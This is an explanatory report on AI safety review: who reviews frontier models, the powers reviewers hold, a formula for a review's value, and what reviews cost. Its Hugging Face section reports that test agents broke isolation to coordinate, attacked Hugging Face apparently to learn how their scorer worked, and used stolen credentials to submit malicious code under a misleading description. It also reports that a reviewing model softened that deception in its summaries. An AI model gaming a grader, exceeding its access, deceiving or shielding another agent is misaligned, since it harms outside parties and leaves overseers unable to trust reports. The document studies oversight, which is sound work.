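# Measuring the costs and value of AI safety review, inside companies and outside them

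## Who reviews the safety of AI models, and what can they do?

An AI safety review examines an AI model, its safeguards or a decision about it, and is done by people who did not build the model or make the decision. Reviewers look for dangers and try to influence what happens next. Most of their work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could act on its own in ways nobody asked for.

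An inside reviewer works for the organisation under review. For example, an OpenAI employee might try to trick an unreleased OpenAI model into explaining how to culture a pathogen. An outside auditor does not work for the developer. The term includes evaluators and inspectors as well as auditors in the accountant's sense. The best-known example is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and how they behave.

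### From training to release

While a developer is still training a model, its staff start to run capability tests. They give the model questions or scenarios in biology, chemistry or hacking and analyse its responses. Developers have written policies, usually called safety frameworks, that tie precautions to capabilities. If a model is good enough at weapons-relevant biology, for example, the framework calls for tighter security and stronger safeguards.

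The developer then builds those safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Reviewers test the safeguards by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides on release. Outside auditors often join late in that cycle. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

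A system card accompanies a model's release and gives test results, sometimes with little detail on how the testers got them. Some developers also write a risk report, which sets out the dangers and the company's reasons for thinking it has them under control. An outside auditor can review the report as well as the model, and METR has done so several times for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reviewing a report differs from testing a model because the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

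After the review, someone decides whether to release the model. A company can have a rule that a failed test stops the launch, but also let an executive override it. The reviewers' findings may be the main topic of the release meeting or only a single line on a slide.

Reviewers also investigate after something goes wrong. They work out what the model did, why the safeguards missed it and what should change. They had plenty of this work in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability.

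This sequence misses risks that arise before release. Developers use their own models internally, often well before the public can, and a model could be stolen or misbehave during that time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that outside checks mostly don't cover this period. A review in the fortnight before release comes too late to prevent problems that occur earlier in internal use.

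### Inside reviewers

Safety teams do much of the reviewing inside a developer, but not everyone on them is a reviewer. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to build it, while colleagues who try to get around those refusals are reviewing it. Both ultimately answer to the executives who decide on the launch.

Other industries have a standard arrangement for this problem, the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who both help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) was among the first papers to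 argue that AI companies should have an internal audit team.

Internal audit is a specific corporate function that examines the company's whole system for managing risk, so not every check by an employee counts as internal audit. Suppose a policy forbids any release until a biology test has found no problems. The safety team runs the test. The internal auditor goes through the records of the last four releases to see whether the test was run each time, who read the result, and whether anyone approved a release despite a bad result, and then reports to the board.

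Schuett expects internal audit to identify risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. He also acknowledges that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. That last limit seems the most serious, because the field has not settled what good practice is.

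Gomez and colleagues, writing about a year later, worked out what such a function might examine. They distinguish three levels:

- Model-level audits ask whether the capability tests reflect what the model really does, and whether the classifiers hold up under attack.
- System-level audits look at the machinery around the model: who can reach its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, and the thing a thief would want), whether logs record what matters, and whether anyone responds to an alarm.
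- Governance-level audits look at who may approve a release, who may override a hold, and how a concern travels upwards.

Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits high on cost, disruption to releases and decay, because new attacks soon make old results out of date. They rate governance-level audits low on all three. The cheapest and most durable audits are therefore the furthest from the model itself, which makes a fixed budget hard to allocate. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Gomez and colleagues favour auditing at a mixture of levels.

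A developer can outsource its whole internal audit function to another firm, or keep a chief audit executive on staff and bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. Outsourcing helps with independence but makes confidential information harder to protect. Timing is a problem under any arrangement. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major model release every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three.

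The board, or one of its committees, sits above all of these. Directors rarely test anything, but they can overrule the chief executive, which no auditor can. This is why Schuett emphasizes the reporting line so strongly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks this broad yet take place at frontier developers, which mostly have tests of particular capabilities and ordinary security certificates.

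### Outside auditors

Some outside auditors are nonprofits, such as METR, which focuses on what models can do autonomously, and SecureBio, which focuses on biology. Others are government bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Companies also sell audits. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and the consulting company Accenture entered the field in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty.

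Outside reviewers are independent, bring specialist knowledge, and think of attacks that the developer's own staff missed. But they have limited access. A team that receives a nearly finished model for a week learns how it behaves in that week's tests, but nothing about the warnings staff raised earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this. They are outside auditors who work within the developer's offices and systems, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access. The team members are still outside auditors, because Anthropic does not employ them, but they can now see much of what an inside reviewer sees.

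### To see, to advise, to publish, to block

Job titles tell us less about a reviewer than four powers do.

A reviewer's first power is access to information. Gomez and colleagues classify the information an auditor might examine as structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, control designs), operational (incident records, interviews with staff) or technical (logs, code, the model itself). An auditor who sees only the policies can check that a rule exists, but she needs the incident records and logs to find out whether anyone obeys it. Access also includes time. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, while a voluntary standard for evaluators states that at least 20 are often necessary.

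Any reviewer can give advice, but its effect depends on who hears it. Internal audit is designed to report to the board, while a tester in the middle of the organisation may reach only her manager. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff who raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If that account is right, reviewers inside the company could see the problem and advise on it, but that was not enough to make the company act.

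Publishing a finding lets customers, investors, regulators and journalists press the developer to fix the problem, though it does not force the developer to act. Employees generally cannot publish without the company's consent, but some outside auditors can. METR, for example, will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic. Auditors' power to publish is weaker when the developer also decides whom to invite next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

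Finally, there is the power to block a release or a training run until somebody deals with the problem. Executives and boards have this power. Internal reviewers have it only if the company gives it to them, and the company can usually take it back. A contract to test a model does not give it to outside auditors. A government can have it if a law grants it.

A review lowers risk only if it changes what someone does, so a reviewer's powers can matter more than their skill. In an invented example, one reviewer finds nine out of ten dangerous flaws, but management acts on only a third of what she reports, so three get fixed. Another reviewer finds only five, but he can hold the release until the developer has fixed all five. He removes more of the danger, even though he is the worse tester. His false alarms also do more harm, because they delay releases that were already safe enough, while hers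 mostly lead to an unnecessary meeting.

### The pledges and laws of late 2026

Until September 2026, an AI developer could treat most safety review as an internal matter. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. More than 100 researchers soon signed a letter asking that such evaluators be "meaningfully independent".

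On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor who also checks them, and an independent board committee that hears from both and makes sure problems get fixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a means of enforcement.

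According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same day.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September on reviewing AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both.

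In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. The state would consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies no longer pick their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

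The recommendations would also let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. California has no such authority today, and the legislature would have to approve it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

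Companies are about to buy a good deal of review, and legislators may soon require more, but there is little agreement on what makes a review good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Anthropic itself says that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A developer could apparently keep its pledge with either a resident team that reads everything or a firm that visits for a few days.

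To measure the value of either arrangement, one needs to know what would have happened without the review. Suppose an outside auditor finds a way past a model's biology safeguards on Monday, and the developer fixes it before release. If the developer's own testers would have found the same flaw on Wednesday, with the release still a week away, the auditor only found it two days sooner. If they would never have found it, the auditor may have prevented a disaster. The auditor's report would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart.

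## How is the value of a safety review calculated?

The value of a safety review is the harm it prevents minus what it costs in money and delay. Before the review, nobody knows whether the model has a dangerous fault, so the calculation uses probabilities and gives an average: what the review would be worth per model if the developer ran it on a great many similar models. For one review before one release, the formula is:

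V = p·d·a·L − [p·d + (1 − p)·q]·D − C

The table defines each letter and gives it a value for a worked example. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real model.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the model has a serious fault | 2% |
| d | detection rate: chance that the reviewer finds the fault if it is there | 50% |
| a | chance that a warning about a real fault leads to a repair that works | 80% |
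| L | loss that a working repair averts | $5 billion |
| q | false-alarm rate: chance of a warning about a model that is safe enough | 5% |
| D | delay cost of one hold on the release | $100 million |
| C | fixed cost of the review | $10 million |

The first part, p·d·a·L, is the benefit. The review prevents harm only if the model has a fault, the reviewer finds it and somebody fixes it. The chance of all three is 2% × 50% × 80%, or 0.8%. Multiplying that by $5 billion gives an average benefit of $40 million.

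The second part is the cost of delay. The formula assumes that every warning holds up the release. The reviewer correctly warns about 1% of models (2% × 50%) and wrongly warns about 4.9% (98% × 5%), so she holds up 5.9% of releases, at an average cost of $5.9 million per model reviewed. Although she wrongly warns about only 5% of safe models, most of her warnings are false alarms because safe models are far more common than faulty ones.

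The fixed cost covers staff, computing and fees, which the developer pays whatever the reviewer finds. Subtracting both costs from the benefit gives the value of the review: $40 million − $5.9 million − $10 million = $24.1 million.

One can also solve the formula for the d at which a review breaks even. Setting V to zero and keeping the other inputs the same gives a d of about 19%, so a reviewer who missed four faults in five would still roughly cover her cost. This is useful because d is hard to estimate exactly, but it's easier to judge whether it is above 19%.

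A high detection rate does not guarantee that a review is valuable, because a reviewer can find every fault by raising the alarm about every model. The benefit then doubles to $80 million, but every release is delayed, at a cost of $100 million each, and the review is worth −$30 million.

The detection rate should also count only faults that nobody else would have caught in time. Suppose the developer's own testers would have found three fifths of the faults that an outside auditor finds. The auditor's detection rate, d, is then 20% instead of 50%, and the value of her review drops from $24.1 million to $0.7 million. The lower figure is her marginal value, which is what she adds to the reviewers already in place.

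### Reviews that cannot change a decision

Suppose the developer will release the model on Friday whatever the reviewer reports. Warnings never lead to repairs, so a is zero and so is the benefit. The release is not held, so there is no delay cost. The value of the review is therefore −C, since the developer has spent $10 million without reducing the danger. A better reviewer would not help, because her higher detection rate would still be multiplied by zero.

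Decision theorists have a general version of this result. They define the value of information as how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns something before making it. Stanford's *Value-of-Information* says that information has no value "if you will not change your decision". The textbook *ArtInt* adds that the value is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the information.

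A safety review can have negative value because it costs money and because, if every warning must stop the release, the developer can't ignore a bad one. In this case, the chance that the fault is real after a warning is about 17% (1% out of 5.9%), so about five warnings in six are false. Holding the release still averts an average of $678 million in losses and costs $100 million, so the developer should follow the rule and hold it.

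The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that decision analysts use other definitions when attitudes to risk matter, such as the most someone should pay for the information. People who would pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss should value the review at more than $24.1 million.

### Private value and social value

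The $24.1 million is the review's social value, its net benefit to everyone including the developer. If the developer bears only 20% of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers bear the rest, it gets only $8 million of the $40 million benefit but still pays the full cost of the delay and the review. The private value is $8 million − $5.9 million − $10 million, or −$7.9 million. A company that cared only about profit would not buy this review, although society would gain from it. The developer would have to bear about 40% of the loss to break even.

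Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may provide too little AI safety, because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, which go to everyone. Companies and countries can also free-ride, spending less because they expect to benefit from what others spend.

The remedy depends on how far private and social value diverge. A developer that bears 20% of the loss would still act on a warning, because a hold costs it $100 million and averts an average of $136 million of its own losses. But it would pay at most $2.1 million for the warnings, not the $10 million they cost, so a subsidy or a law requiring the review would be enough. If the developer bears only 10% of the loss, a hold averts an average of $68 million of its own losses, and it does better by ignoring the warning. Even a free review is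 then useless unless somebody else can block the release.

Losses from delay also differ between the developer and society. The developer loses any sales that go to a rival during a hold, but those customers still get a model, so society loses less. However, users may miss out on a better model in the meantime, and most of that loss will not appear in the developer's accounts.

### Deterrence, learning and assurance

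The calculation so far counts only the benefit of finding faults in the model under review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe several other benefits. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in how reviews are valued, and they argue for these benefits without measuring them. The mechanisms they describe are still plausible.

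One is deterrence. A developer that expects an independent review may build better safeguards earlier. Suppose that without the prospect of a review, 3% of its models would have had a serious fault, and the prospect brings this down to 2%. The drop is worth 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is more than the $40 million from the faults that the reviewer catches. (One would have to subtract whatever the developer spent on the extra care.)

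Deterrence also makes the reviewer's record look worse. Without it, she would have found 1.5 faulty models in every hundred, but now she finds one. Someone who counts findings would conclude that the review had become less useful. Review could also increase the number of faulty models, if a developer that expects someone else to catch its mistakes does less testing of its own.

Another benefit, Brundage and colleagues point out, is that auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns and pass on safeguards that work. What they learn from today's most capable models can also help them test weaker ones that later pose similar risks. The developer that paid for the review gains nothing when its rivals fix their models, so this benefit adds to the review's social value but not its private value. A strict confidentiality agreement could prevent auditors from sharing these lessons at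 all.

Assurance is the confidence that a review gives to people outside the developer. A hospital that wants to use a model can't inspect it properly. Such customers can rely on a credible audit instead of each investigating the model themselves. The audit could also help a customer show later that it took reasonable care, a standard the law has not yet settled.

Some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI because they cannot estimate the risk, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the data insurers need. Investors could use audits to tell careful developers from those that only claim to be careful. Investors also have reason to want the whole industry audited, because one accident can set back every company in an industry, including the safer ones. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example.

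Even a review that finds nothing can be valuable as assurance, because it may change what a customer or insurer does. If a good report brings the developer $8 million in extra profit, the review's private value rises from −$7.9 million to just above zero, which makes it worth buying. But customers see the report without knowing the detection rate, so a lenient auditor might bring in the same $8 million while finding almost nothing. If customers then trust a faulty model with more important work, the loss gets bigger. Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance so that outsiders can tell how thorough an audit was.

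### How regulators price averted harm

The $5 billion loss has to cover deaths and injuries as well as damaged property. Government agencies account for deaths in such calculations using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to save one life on average, and that amount is the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

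The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which lists the current values. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and prices and real incomes have risen since. At $14.2 million per death, a $5 billion loss is equivalent to about 350 deaths with no other damage.

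Agencies do not always agree on the dollar value of a life. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to count a child's life at twice the adult value, but in February 2026 it went back to one value for all ages, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. The commission's Federal Register notice (2026) quotes W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

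The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a dollar value on radiation exposure itself, measured in person-rem. One person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* values each person-rem averted at $7,300 in 2025 dollars. The commission gets this figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life of $12.6 million by the chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer, 5.8 in 10,000. Shielding that spares a plant's workers 100 person-rem is therefore worth up to $730,000. Analysts repeat the calculation at $4,300 and $10,700 per person-rem to see how much the uncertainty matters.

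The price was $2,000 in 1995. The NRC (2022) raised it to $5,200 in 2014 dollars, mainly because it now valued a statistical life at $9 million instead of $3 million. The NRC also tells its staff when to use a higher price, for rare accidents in which some people receive high doses.

An AI safety reviewer could use the first of the NRC's two numbers but not the second. If she found a way past a model's biology safeguards, she would need to know how many deaths the flaw would cause on average to put a price on her finding, and nobody has a figure comparable to 5.8 in 10,000. Even for radiation, the evidence is thin at low doses. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a small increase is very hard to detect, as the radiation researcher David Brenner explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

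### What happens when the loss is catastrophic

For the worst dangers, p and L may each be uncertain by a factor of 100. The next table shows what the same review is worth if the true value is ten times lower or higher than in the example.

| What changes | Ten times lower | As in the example | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (0.2%, 2% or 20%) | −$11.1 million | $24.1 million | $376 million |
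| L ($500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion) | −$11.9 million | $24.1 million | $384 million |
| both | −$14.7 million | $24.1 million | $3.98 billion |

A review wastes at most about $15 million if the danger is small, whereas skipping it costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars if the danger is large. Uncertainty about the loss is therefore a reason to review more. If the three values of L are equally likely, the review is worth $132 million on average, more than five times its worth at the middle value, and nine tenths of the benefit comes from the $50 billion case.

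The answer therefore also depends on the case people know least about. Suppose a fault could help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. At the Department of Transportation's price per life, the loss is $14.2 trillion. With the rest of the example unchanged, the review is worth $553 million if the chance of such a fault is 1 in 10,000 and about $42 million if it is 1 in 100,000, but it loses $9 million if the chance is 1 in a million. Nobody can test which of these probabilities is right for something that has never happened. Applying a price based on small individual risks to a million deaths at once is also questionable.

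Jones (2025) makes this kind of calculation for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. How much society should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

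Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in 33% of the runs the best amount was zero. Assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% in his main case also makes the best amount zero, because even the first dollar spent on safety is then worth less than a dollar of ordinary consumption. Jones's estimate covers every kind of protection, of which safety reviews would be only a small part, but it too depends heavily on a risk that nobody can measure.

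Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find another very low threshold in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They conclude that even if transformative AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They add that if nobody can stop its development, society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the danger, even if the estimated risk is as low as 1%. For comparison, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

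### Should anyone calculate at all?

The best argument for calculating a review's value is that someone will decide whether to do the review even without a calculation. A developer that skips a $10 million review has in effect judged it to be worth less than $10 million. If the developer writes down its estimates of p and L, other people can at least dispute them.

The nuclear industry shows what can go wrong when no number defines how much safety is enough. For about 50 years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limit. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio that this began as a fair idea but in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is reasonable. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared it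 to requiring people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, on top of obeying the speed limit.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, explain that plants could instead compare the cost of a protective measure with the price of the radiation it averts. The example price is the old $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A plant that used it without adjustment would value protection at almost 30% less than it would using the NRC's current figure. The rule could take effect in early 2027.

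Opponents worry that a calculation can be used to justify ending protective practices. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says that dropping the principle would remove companies' incentive to keep up practices that have protected workers and the public. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure as a benefit of the new rule without calculating the increase, and argues that more radiation should be counted as a cost. Putting a price on averted radiation did not settle which effects the analysis should count, or whether to count them as costs or benefits.

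These objections are more serious for AI because p is largely guesswork, so whoever picks it can get the answer they want. A developer in a hurry to release will prefer a small p, and an evaluator looking for work will prefer a large one. A result of $24.1 million also looks far more precise than the guesses behind it.

So the formula is a poor way to put a dollar value on a review of a catastrophic risk, but it is more useful for finding break-even points. In the example, the review pays for itself if p is above 0.77%, and a board might agree that p is above that threshold even if its members disagree about whether it is 2% or 10%.

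It is also good at comparing reviews of the same model, because they share the same p and L. The reviewer who finds nine faults in ten but sees only a third of them fixed has a d·a of 30%, while her colleague who finds five in ten and gets them all fixed has a d·a of 50%. If they cost the same and cause the same delays, he is the better choice whether p is 2% or 0.002%. If he costs more, the choice depends on p and L again. With the example's numbers, his extra 20 percentage points are worth $20 million.

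## What does a safety review cost?

The worked example used invented costs of $10 million for a review and $100 million for delaying a release. Real reviews have at least six costs, and different people bear them.

| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | The developer, for inside reviewers. The developer, donors or taxpayers, for outside auditors | Hours spent on the review, times pay and overheads |
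| Computing | Whoever supplies it, which is often the developer even when the auditor is independent | Amount used, at the price a customer would pay or at the supplier's own cost |
| Time of the staff whom reviewers question | The developer | Hours logged, times the value of the work they put off |
| Delay | The developer, and users who wait for the model | Days the review added to the launch date, times what each day was worth |
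| False alarms | The developer, and users who lose features they could safely have had | Number of warnings that turn out to be wrong, times the cost of each |
| Leaks | The developer, the auditor, and anyone harmed by what gets out | Chance of a leak times the loss, plus the cost of precautions |

Companies also spend money on meeting legal rules, whether or not that makes a model safer.

### The Hugging Face investigation

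The best record of what a single review cost comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

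OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, and the third was a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices.

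The investigators ended up spending six days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together in their first draft, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second draft, they noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators revised and expanded their report after each visit. If they had stopped on schedule, the review would have taken only two days on site, but it would have relied on a much poorer sample.

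METR accepted free credits for OpenAI's models but took no payment from the company. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits, or about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Reading the transcripts by hand would have cost much more. Many of them ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the average was 2 million tokens, or 1.5 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all of them, which is about 65 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, reading them all once would cost $13 million.

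The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran that same model, and the rest ran an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut off. The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the humans could check only some of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

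Sol also tended to side with whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

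The investigators still think they could not have done similar work in the time available without AI. A different company's model might have been more neutral, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts. Using Sol probably reduced the risk of leaks but increased the risk of error.

The $400,000 also paid for a fairly narrow review. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. The investigators acknowledge they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

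### Reviewers' pay and evaluators' budgets

The report doesn't give the investigators' pay, but it was probably less than the cost of computing. Three people spent six days on site, so each would have had to cost about $22,000 a day to match the $400,000. Even if all three worked full time from the agreement on 29 July until publication on 26 August, or about 60 person-days in total, each would have had to cost almost $6,700 a day.

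High pay at AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's ability to grow. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR's main constraint is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes this harder. Someone who takes a lower salary at a nonprofit evaluator is in effect paying part of the cost of its reviews, which the nonprofit's accounts won't show.

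Donors pay for most of METR's work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, for a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. If METR had to buy its own computing, about 40 investigations on the scale of the Hugging Face one would use up the $17 million, leaving nothing to pay staff.

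AI companies give METR access and tokens for its evaluations and research, so METR doesn't have to buy all of them. It is stricter about cash. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This is stricter than a rule Barnes has described, under which individual employees could give if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR has to replace the money it turns down with money from other donors, so independence also has a cost, mostly in fundraising.

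Other organisations' budgets give a rough sense of scale:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had raised $7.5 million at its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is about $930,000 per person if the money was for one year, or $310,000 a year if it was for three, and the article doesn't give the period. The institute mainly argues for audits and works out how to do them, so this is not the price of an audit.
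- Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists a general grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 and a separate $600,000 for computing in July on Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The computing grant would have paid for one and a half Hugging Face investigations.

In September, Anthropic and Accenture announced a much larger plan. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, more than ten times METR's share of the 2024 grant.

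But the $1 billion is an expected investment in capacity, so it doesn't show what a review costs. It could include hiring, training and software, and some of what Accenture builds could serve other clients. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has said it will pay Accenture directly for its work, but eventually wants governments or a shared fund to pay. Neither company has explained whether Anthropic's payments count towards the $1 billion.

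### Computing

The dollar value of a developer's free credits depends on whose costs are counted. The $400,000 is presumably what a customer would have paid. Providing the credits probably cost OpenAI less, unless it had to turn paying customers away. An auditor without free credits would have to pay the full price.

Money alone might not be enough for a review, because developers limit how fast each customer can use a model. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million for the second visit and to 400 million for the third. An auditor with $400,000 of her own and an ordinary customer's limit might have needed weeks to do the same reading.

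TNW also reported that OpenAI "already spends 20% of compute watching its own systems", but it cited no OpenAI document for this and did not specify what the 20% is a share of. The sum would be enormous if it is a share of all OpenAI's computing, but could be far smaller if it is a share of only the computing that runs its internal agents. Either way, most of it probably pays for safeguards rather than review.

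Anthropic has published percentages with a clearer denominator. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July, as did 12% of the computing for research done by AI models. These figures don't separate review from other safety work either, and converting them to dollars would require knowing how much Anthropic spends on computing for research rather than for serving customers.

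### The time of the developer's staff

The Hugging Face investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI staff also assembled three rounds of data and helped examine almost 19 million more entries from the agents' messaging system. They reviewed drafts to decide what to redact as well, but nobody has published how many hours all this work took.

A developer could get a low estimate by multiplying the hours people spend on a review by their salaries. For a crude high estimate, it could use revenue per employee instead. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that this was $6.6 million at Anthropic over the latest 12 months, which is about $26,000 per working day. Nine people each giving up half a day would then cost about $120,000. The real cost is usually much lower, because most of a company's revenue does not depend on what one researcher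 does in one afternoon.

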